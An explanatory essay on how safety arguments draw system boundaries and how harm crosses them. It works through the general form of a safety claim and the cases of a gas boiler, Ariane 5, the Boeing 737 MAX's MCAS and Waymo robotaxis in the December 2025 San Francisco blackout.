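# System boundaries in AI safety arguments and the harms that cross them

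## What a system boundary is and why a safety argument needs one

A system boundary separates the system whose safety engineers are assessing from everything else. Anyone who argues that an aircraft, a reactor or a chatbot is safe has to draw this boundary and make assumptions about what lies outside it, such as how hard the wind will blow, how a pilot will react or what users will do with an answer. If one of those assumptions is false, people can be harmed even when everything the engineers claimed about the system itself was correct. This problem is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI developers face it with systems whose boundaries are harder to identify.

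Much of the vocabulary comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the two. The analyst chooses this boundary rather than finding it in nature. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of finding hazards, calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". For example, the system can be a gas boiler, with the flat around it as the environment, or the boiler together with its exhaust pipe, or the whole building.

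A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in the environment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers can't control. They can control the release, so the analyst treats the release as the hazard and assumes the worst wind. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the safety of critical systems, place hazards in the environment instead. Under either definition, nobody can judge a system safe without specifying its environment. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific aeroplane.

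A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Habli and colleagues concede that the method lacks robust evidence and that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible.

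The definition refers to a stated system and a stated environment, so whoever writes a safety case has to specify both. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy publishes guidance on robots and autonomous systems. According to its entry *Defining system scope*, "anything that falls outside of that system definition will not be considered" in the assurance process, and responsibility for it lies elsewhere. The entry offers little help with choosing the boundary, and its "Practical guidance" section reads "To be determined."

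### The general form of a safety claim

At the top of a safety case stands a claim. Written out in full, it has this form:

> In every environment in E where assumptions A hold, system S causes harms in H with probability at most r over period T.

In symbols, P(S causes a harm in H during T | e) ≤ r for every e in E for which A(e) is true.

S is one exact configuration of the system. E is the range of surroundings the claim covers. For a driverless car, E is the "operational design domain", the roads, weather and speeds for which the designers built the car. A contains what the analyst assumes about those surroundings without proof, and H lists the harms that count. The last two letters stand for the probability of harm and the period it covers, and the probability means little without the period. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a typical requirement for critical systems, a probability of failure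 below 10⁻⁹ per hour sustained for 20 hours, which comes to at most about two in a hundred million over the whole period.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the analyst's confidence in the claim as a separate judgement from the number r, though the two are easy to confuse. An analyst who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. That doubt can outweigh a tiny r, because if the claim is false, the true rate is higher than r by an unknown amount.

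A claim of this form becomes easier to establish, but less useful, when an assumption is added to A, because the claim then has fewer environments to cover. Removing a harm from H, shortening T or raising r has the same effect. If no real environment meets the assumptions, the claim is true by default and offers no protection.

The claim gives no bound outside E or where A fails. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) therefore ask developers for an additional claim that the system stays sufficiently safe when it operates outside its defined context, whether a human has taken over as planned or the system has strayed.

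### A certified boiler and a poisoned neighbour

Suppose a manufacturer certifies a gas boiler in a second-floor flat. A fan blows the boiler's exhaust into a duct shared with the flats above. S is the boiler as it left the factory, including the small burner drift that the manufacturer allows for between services. E is every flat where no more than four boilers share a duct. A is the assumption that the top of the duct is clear and that an engineer services the boiler once a year. H is carbon monoxide poisoning of people who live in the flat, r is one in a million, and T is the first twelve months. Even if the manufacturer's claim is true, carbon monoxide can still kill people in this building.

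In March a repairman replaces the fan with a cheaper one. The burner then gets too little air, so the fuel burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide. The boiler is no longer S, so the certificate in the kitchen drawer no longer applies to it.

The building can also change while the boiler stays the same. Suppose a new owner upstairs connects a fifth boiler, the duct cannot carry the load, and exhaust backs up into the lowest flat. With five boilers connected, the building is no longer in E. A roofer who lays a sheet over the top of the duct does the same damage with only four boilers connected, but then the building is still in E and A has failed. The difference between these accidents is partly a matter of classification, since the manufacturer could have included the clear duct in E. It matters more that somebody writes the condition down and somebody checks that it holds.

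The harm can also fall outside H. Suppose the burner has drifted, within its tolerance, and makes some carbon monoxide. The fan carries the gas out of the flat, as designed, but it seeps through a cracked duct joint into a fourth-floor bedroom and kills the woman who sleeps there. Her death does not count against the claim because she does not live in the certified flat. If the duct had been intact and a seal in the boiler had perished in the thirteenth month instead, the victim would have been someone the claim covers, but the harm would have come after T.

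Even a perfect match leaves the risk r. If two million homes have such boilers, each exactly at the permitted limit, we should expect about two poisonings a year even though the claim is true in every home. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise point out that a minor risk from everyday AI may become intolerable when a product repeats it on a vast scale.

Some real buildings in Britain have had a similar fault. According to *Gas boilers* (2010), a notice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a government safety regulator, boilers with fans could be placed on internal walls, and from the mid-1990s builders ran their exhaust pipes, or flues, through ceiling voids between homes. HSE first issued an alert in 2008, after a death that year. The danger arose when a boiler ran badly and its flue was also faulty. The law obliged gas engineers to check the flue, but they often could not do so when it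 was inside a ceiling, so the safety of the installation rested on an assumption nobody could test, that the flue was sound. The gas industry's revised guidance required inspection hatches by the end of 2012, which made the assumption checkable without moving the system boundary. From April 2013 the guidance also allowed, in some circumstances, a carbon monoxide monitor in the void that shuts the system off, and adding this monitor brings part of the void inside the boundary.

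Many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended, as the example of the neighbour on the fourth floor illustrates. Safety researchers have long insisted on this point, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make it in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) calculates the expected loss from failures by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the expected severity of that harm. This formula covers only harm that results from a failure. The earlier paper that introduced it, by Srivastava and Sah, assumed that harm without failure has probability zero, which leaves out the harm to the neighbour. *R-BED* adds separate pathways for harm from intended behaviour and harm from misuse. Srivastava has not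 yet tested the method empirically, but the reason for adding these pathways is logical and doesn't depend on such a test.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and stable designs. Many AI applications lack this stability because they run on a language model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After an update, the safety case describes a configuration that no longer exists, and the application's owner may not know it.

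### Why some boundary is unavoidable

Widening the boundary cannot bring everything inside the system, because each addition has surroundings of its own. The boiler's manufacturer could add the duct, then the other boilers, the people who maintain them, the gas supply and the weather, and there would still be an environment outside. The number of combinations to test also grows much faster than the number of conditions. Forty conditions that can each be present or absent combine in more than a trillion ways, and an engineer who tested one combination every second would need about 35,000 years. Most real conditions have more than two values, so the actual number of combinations would usually be higher.

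Engineers therefore simplify the analysis, often by using a "design basis event", a worst case that they justify and then design for, such as the largest credible tsunami at a nuclear plant. If the plant can withstand that tsunami, they don't have to analyse smaller ones separately. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the approach as systematic, but warn that for AI it may be difficult to list a set of events with adequate coverage.

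Simplification of this kind is legitimate if people can see it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, accept that safety arguments need models and abstractions to be manageable. They call acceptable simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", and want developers to extract these from the safety case and ask whether each is true enough for the decision. They also want a description of the system to state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. This distinction is useful because a safety case can depend heavily on something in the environment without providing assurance about it.

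Advice differs on where to draw the boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts that the designers have some control over, because engineers can only remove hazards they have some power over. Kroll and colleagues would include as much of a system's development, operation and management as the analyst needs to trace the paths to harm. The first rule leaves out the cracked duct, because the boiler's manufacturer has no control over it, while the second includes it, because the path to the neighbour's death runs through it. The narrower rule can still protect her, provided that the manufacturer counts her death as a loss and assumes the worst about the duct, as Leveson and Thomas would demand. An analyst using the wider rule would find the duct sooner, but would find it hard to know where to stop. Kroll and colleagues' definition of an AI system includes cultural beliefs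 and "political-economic forces", and it is hard to see how anyone would put a value of r on those.

### The worry that boundaries for AI systems are too narrow

Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI developers currently draw the system boundary too narrowly. They write that a known cause of failure in critical systems is drawing the boundary around the equipment and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. In AI, the equipment is the algorithm, and a boundary drawn around it leaves out members of the public who find uses that no designer had in mind, as well as the infrastructure that distributes updates to all customers. To illustrate the risk from update infrastructure, they cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world.

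Bloomfield and Rushby draw their evidence from aviation. By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that the finished system meets its safety requirements. Accidents have come instead from failures of requirements validation, the step in which engineers check that those requirements deal with all the hazards, often because the engineers misunderstood the environment. If AI followed the same pattern, tests of the model alone would miss most causes of accidents. But verification works in aviation because engineers understand their software in detail and spend heavily on checking it. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that nobody has comparable knowledge of how a trained model works, so AI developers may have to worry about failures in both steps.

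General-purpose models make the boundary harder to draw because their developers sell them as components for applications that do not exist yet. The companies that build those applications then have to describe the environment and find the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, add that AI may become so embedded in social life that "the system boundary is wider than anticipated", and urge regulators to target the deployed system and its context as well as the model.

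Safety work varies a good deal in where it draws the system boundary and how clearly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws it around the whole organisation of an AI developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no description that settled whether the "model" under review included the tools and software around it.

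A wider boundary can even make a safety case easier to write, since it gives engineers more places to put protection. Barrett and colleagues considered RobotCorp, a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. They could not make the case for deployment as first framed. They then enlarged the system to include the software development process, how the company learns from experience and the robots' surroundings, and added controls there, including changes to the robots that limit the damage if harmful code gets through. The case became feasible, partly because the company would now decide only whether to invest in further controls and evidence, and would leave the deployment decision for later. The underlying model, Google's Gemini 2.5, stayed outside the system boundary, as part of the environment. RobotCorp vouches for its own configured copy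 for three months at a time, and must validate the system again before a new version of the model may add code to its products.

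## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about the flight path and the pilot

Engineers can easily miss the need for a new safety check when a component stays the same and only its surroundings change. Ariane 5, an uncrewed European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke apart about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The European and French space agencies appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, whose report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

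### Ariane 5: old software on a new flight path

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement so that the main computer could steer the engine nozzles. It calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range and can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value became too large for the 16-bit format. The conversion failed and the system's processor shut down.

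Engineers had analysed every such conversion and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's load within 80 per cent of its capacity. They reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or had a large margin of safety. For horizontal bias this was true on Ariane 4, where the value could not grow large enough to overflow in the first 40 seconds of flight. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

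In terms of the general safety claim, S was practically the same device, but Ariane 5's flight path was outside the E for which the engineers' reasoning held. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had even agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the device's specification. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, so an outside reviewer had little chance of noticing the assumption.

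The calculation that failed served no purpose during the flight. It was part of a function that aligns the device before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, the device entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. The designers let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after that so that, if the countdown stopped in those last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change something that worked. On Ariane 5 the 50 seconds began three seconds before the ignition command, so the function would have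 stopped about ten seconds after it caused the failure.

The rocket's backup inertial reference system had the same hardware and software as the active one. Since it sensed the same motion, its value overflowed too, and it shut down about a twentieth of a second before the active system did. The main computer therefore had nothing to switch to. It processed an error pattern from the active system as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

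An identical backup protects against random hardware faults. If each device has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, both will break on about one flight in a million. But a design error that stops one device will also stop the other. The Board criticised the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. The specification required the processor to shut down after any software error, which makes sense if the hardware is broken and a working backup is available. On this flight, the rule shut down two working devices that could have continued to supply their best estimates.

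Realistic tests would have revealed the problem. The supplier tested the device rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the specification did not include them. Engineers also simulated complete flights, but with software models in place of the real devices. They had planned to use the real ones but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because they couldn't generate precise enough test signals and partly because they considered the device already qualified. The Board accepted the technical arguments, but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the device for the new rocket. When investigators ran the software with the trajectory of the lost flight, they reproduced the failure.

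The Board recommended that specifications and test requirements include trajectory data, and that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about its input values. It also wanted suppliers to declare any limits on their equipment's use. With such a declaration, someone could have compared the device's limits with Ariane 5's flight path before the launch.

### How MCAS worked and how Boeing expanded it

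The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, also combined old equipment with new functions, but the assumption that failed most conspicuously was about its pilots. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls.

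Boeing countered this tendency partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described how it worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). If a pilot was flying manually with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor reported an angle of attack above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reported angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

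The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between flights, so a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. The sensors sit on the outside of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can damage them. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

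MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could add up. When accident investigators later tried MCAS in a simulator, two activations that the pilot did not correct made the control column too heavy to move.

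### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Boeing had to rate the severity of an unwanted MCAS activation as "minor", "major", "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It chose "major" for normal flight, which meant that the fault might make the aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. After expanding MCAS in 2016, Boeing reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the "major" rating, which did not require a second sensor.

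This rating depended on the pilots. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the fault and counter it with ordinary movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. The fault would keep a crew busy for only a few seconds if they did all this, but they could lose the aircraft if they did not. The assumption about pilots thus justified the mild rating, which justified using a single sensor. Using only one sensor made it more likely that a crew would have to respond as Boeing had assumed.

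Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities, whose report *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation. Boeing allowed one second for a pilot to recognise the fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. At the same rate, the full 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who needed ten seconds would face the whole movement.

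The three-second figure came from FAA guidance instructing test pilots to wait at least three seconds after recognising a fault before they began to recover. Test pilots know which fault is coming and could otherwise react unrealistically fast. Manufacturers seem to have read this minimum delay as a prediction that airline pilots, who do not expect the fault, would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies that supported the figure, which went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

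Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In 2012 simulator sessions, one test pilot took about four seconds to respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The House committee found this result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA. One slow response does not show how often airline crews would respond slowly, and the same documents gave four seconds as typical. But Boeing's more favourable finding relied on teamwork and on training pilots to recognise the fault.

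Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, within hours of the approval of the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew either. Minutes from 2013 recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, gave Congress a different reason, testifying that the company wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details.

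### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found a serious gap in these tests, which did not simulate a failed sensor. To imitate an unwanted activation, Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it left out the sensor failure because it wanted to study the response to the movement, whatever its cause.

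In a real aircraft, a falsely high angle-of-attack reading activates MCAS, shakes the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and triggers alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differ. The pilots in the simulator had one problem with an obvious remedy, whereas a crew with a failed sensor faces several apparent problems at once, each with its own checklist, and has to work out which is most urgent. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

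The gap can be written as a difference between two probabilities. Boeing's tests were evidence about

P(correct response | the stabiliser moves by itself),

but the safety of the single-sensor design depended on

P(correct response | a sensor fails, the stabiliser moves and the other alerts sound).

Ignoring the cause of a fault is a reasonable simplification when the cause affects the pilot only through that fault. Here the failed sensor also triggered other alerts, which could make the pilot less likely to respond correctly.

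Boeing's engineers had discussed these other effects at a meeting in June 2016, when they considered what would happen if a sensor falsely reported a high angle. According to the minutes, they noted that other systems, such as the stall warning, would also react, and they called MCAS "small in comparison" and saw no need for a redesign. They apparently treated the other alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the alarms could also distract the crew from it.

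Sources disagree about how thorough the tests were. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator sessions covered an MCAS movement up to the system's maximum. But according to AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing had not tested either the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated false activations.

### Three flights with a failed sensor

A Lion Air crew in Indonesia was the first of three crews to face the problem. The left sensor on their 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the electric trim motor, then switched it on again. When the problem returned, he switched the motor off and left it off. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

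The aircraft took off again on 29 October 2018 with different pilots. It still had the same sensor fault, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly for the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to respond by switching off the electric trim and leaving it off. On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the trim, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before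 the crash, the electric trim was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the toll of the two crashes to 346.

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none of them, including the crew that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian flight also suggests that telling pilots about the right switches was not enough, since its pilots had discussed them and apparently used them.

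Indonesia's final report, as summarised in *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), listed nine contributing factors and concluded that Boeing's actions alone would not have caused the accident. But a safety assessment has to allow for imperfect crews and maintenance, because airlines will always have some of both. The NTSB likewise cited a general view among industry experts that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

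### A number that can be checked and a person who varies

The faulty assumption about Ariane 5 was that its horizontal bias would stay within a limit. The flight path determines whether it does, so one realistic simulation would have been enough to expose the error. An assumption about how pilots will react is harder to check because people differ, and the same person may react differently on another day. Engineers would have to present the fault, with all its alerts, to many ordinary airline pilots who are not expecting it, and they would still only have an estimate of how often pilots fail to react as assumed.

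A safety claim can include such an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fault sets off MCAS on one flight in a million, and that a fraction q of crews fail to recover. The chance of losing the aircraft this way is then q × 10⁻⁶ per flight. If we assume that pilots always recover, q is zero and so is the calculated risk. If one crew in ten fails, the risk is one in ten million per flight. Assuming one-hour flights, the design would meet the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour that Bloomfield and Rushby cite only if no more than one crew in a thousand failed. A design can therefore rely heavily on its pilots without anyone stating that it does.

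Like Ariane 5, the 737 MAX reused a component from its predecessor. Its angle-of-attack sensors were the same as those on the previous generation of 737s, which had no MCAS. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, certification concentrated on what the Joint Authorities Technical Review calls "change and areas affected by the change". The sensors fell outside this scope because they had not changed and MCAS did not affect them. But they could affect MCAS, and did so on all three flights. The panel recommended that certification also cover areas that affect a change.

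Boeing had already used a safer version of MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. According to the House committee, the tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power. A pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the control column. The version Boeing first delivered on the 737 MAX had none of these protections.

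The panel wanted certification to treat the aircraft, its flight crew and its maintenance crew as one system, and systems-theoretic hazard analysis also includes human operators in the system. Moving pilots from the environment into the system would not make them more reliable, but engineers would have to analyse how pilots behave, as they analyse a sensor or a motor, instead of assuming the right response.

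### Boeing's position and what regulators changed

Boeing maintained it had followed the rules. It told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage them with well-understood techniques. It also said it had informed regulators of the expansion many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests.

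This defence has some support. The international panel found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots complied with FAA regulations and guidance. A draft FAA review from early 2019 also found that Boeing had met all certification requirements, though it implied that the assumptions about reaction times were faulty, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020). The House committee saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months as evidence against the rules themselves. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, CBS News reported.

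Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft after the second crash. Boeing (2019) said that its redesigned MCAS would compare both sensors and act only if they agreed. It would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overpower it with the control column. These changes make the aircraft depend less on a quick and correct response from the pilots, because a single failed sensor should no longer activate MCAS and a crew that reacts slowly has less to overcome.

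The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines made the design changes and trained their pilots under FAA-approved programmes (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020). It also required new wiring, a test of the sensors, and software to give an alert when the two sensors disagree. Boeing had previously offered this alert as an option, according to Aviation Today (2020). EASA, the European Union's regulator, set out its own conditions two months later in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

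The NTSB's seven recommendations applied to more than the 737 MAX. It wanted the FAA to require that when manufacturers of any large airliner assume pilots will respond to a fault immediately and correctly, they consider every alert that could accompany the fault. It also asked for design standards for systems that show crews which action is most urgent, and for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had known since at least 2002 that such methods were lacking. That year, a joint study reported that nobody could estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought researchers had probably developed better methods, but manufacturers still did not have to use them.

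## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, and some got in the way of firefighters and an ambulance. The cars had a procedure for dark traffic lights and mostly followed it. In uncertain cases, a car sent a request for confirmation to remote staff and waited for the answer. Waymo's procedure relied on staff to answer promptly, much as Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within seconds, but prompt answers became less likely as more cars sent requests at once.

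### The safety argument for a single car

Much of the vocabulary for driverless cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. A driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed it for, can be very narrow. In one of J3016's examples, a lorry collects parts from a sea port and may drive only in daylight, inside the port and along fixed roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

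If a car leaves its ODD, or something it needs for driving breaks, it has to fall back to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might return to its depot, park on the shoulder or stop in its lane. Waymo claims Level 4 for its cars, the second-highest of the six levels of automation. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a human driver.

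These definitions suggest a safety argument in two steps. The car drives safely inside its ODD, and when it cannot continue, it stops in a way that keeps the risk low. In the general safety claim, S is one car with its software, and H consists mainly of crashes. A company can extend the argument to many cars. If each car causes p harms per hour on average, n cars should cause n × p harms per hour. This holds even if the cars tend to fail at the same moment, because averages add up regardless, but it requires p to stay the same as n grows.

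J3016 has an entry for "fleet operations", which include dispatching cars, managing emergencies and arranging remote assistance, but a car's level of automation depends only on the roles of the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. An ODD could include a limit on how busy the remote staff are, but none of J3016's examples does. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2026) proposes criteria for deciding whether a driving system is ready for deployment, and acknowledges that these require appropriate safety management practices. The argument for a single car therefore includes an assumption in A about the organisation that runs the car.

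Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, described a weakness in the minimal risk condition itself in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022). J3016 lets the condition depend on what the particular car can do. If the condition means whatever stop a car can manage, every car that can stop will achieve it. Smith proposes distinguishing the stop a car can attain from the stop we should expect of it, given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, a stop in the lane is both the best the car can do and all we should expect. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed because we should expect it to reach the shoulder.

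### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Some traffic lights had failed by noon. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. The cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. In some cases a car sent a request to remote assistance staff, who advise the cars without driving them, to confirm that it could proceed. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to the company's blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

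Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and the staff took longer to answer them. Some of the waiting cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

The trouble started earlier, according to city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on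 hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's account and the city's can both be right, since Waymo was describing requests across its fleet and the city was describing individual cars. But a company that watches only the total volume of requests will be slow to notice such early problems.

The most serious delays came in the hour before Waymo suspended its service. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters set out at 5:32 pm for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher who rang the hotline about it at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis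 during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo cars also blocked the city's public transport vehicles in at least seven places, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

The city received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after the suspension. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars already on the street still had to drive through the blackout to a parking space or depot.

SFMTA warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. The city received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not concern driverless cars. But the hotline that went unanswered during the blackout had failed before. During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

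### What the published figures count

At a conference with the regulator in early January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. In its filing three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that the fleet had logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there.

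Several accounts soon reported the count of 1,593 stops as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and Local News Matters wrote that over 1,500 vehicles became inoperable. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote in its official summary of a March city hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But if only 829 cars drove in the area, no more than 829 can have stalled there. The total counts repeat stops by the same car and averages nearly two stops per car. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of different cars that stopped.

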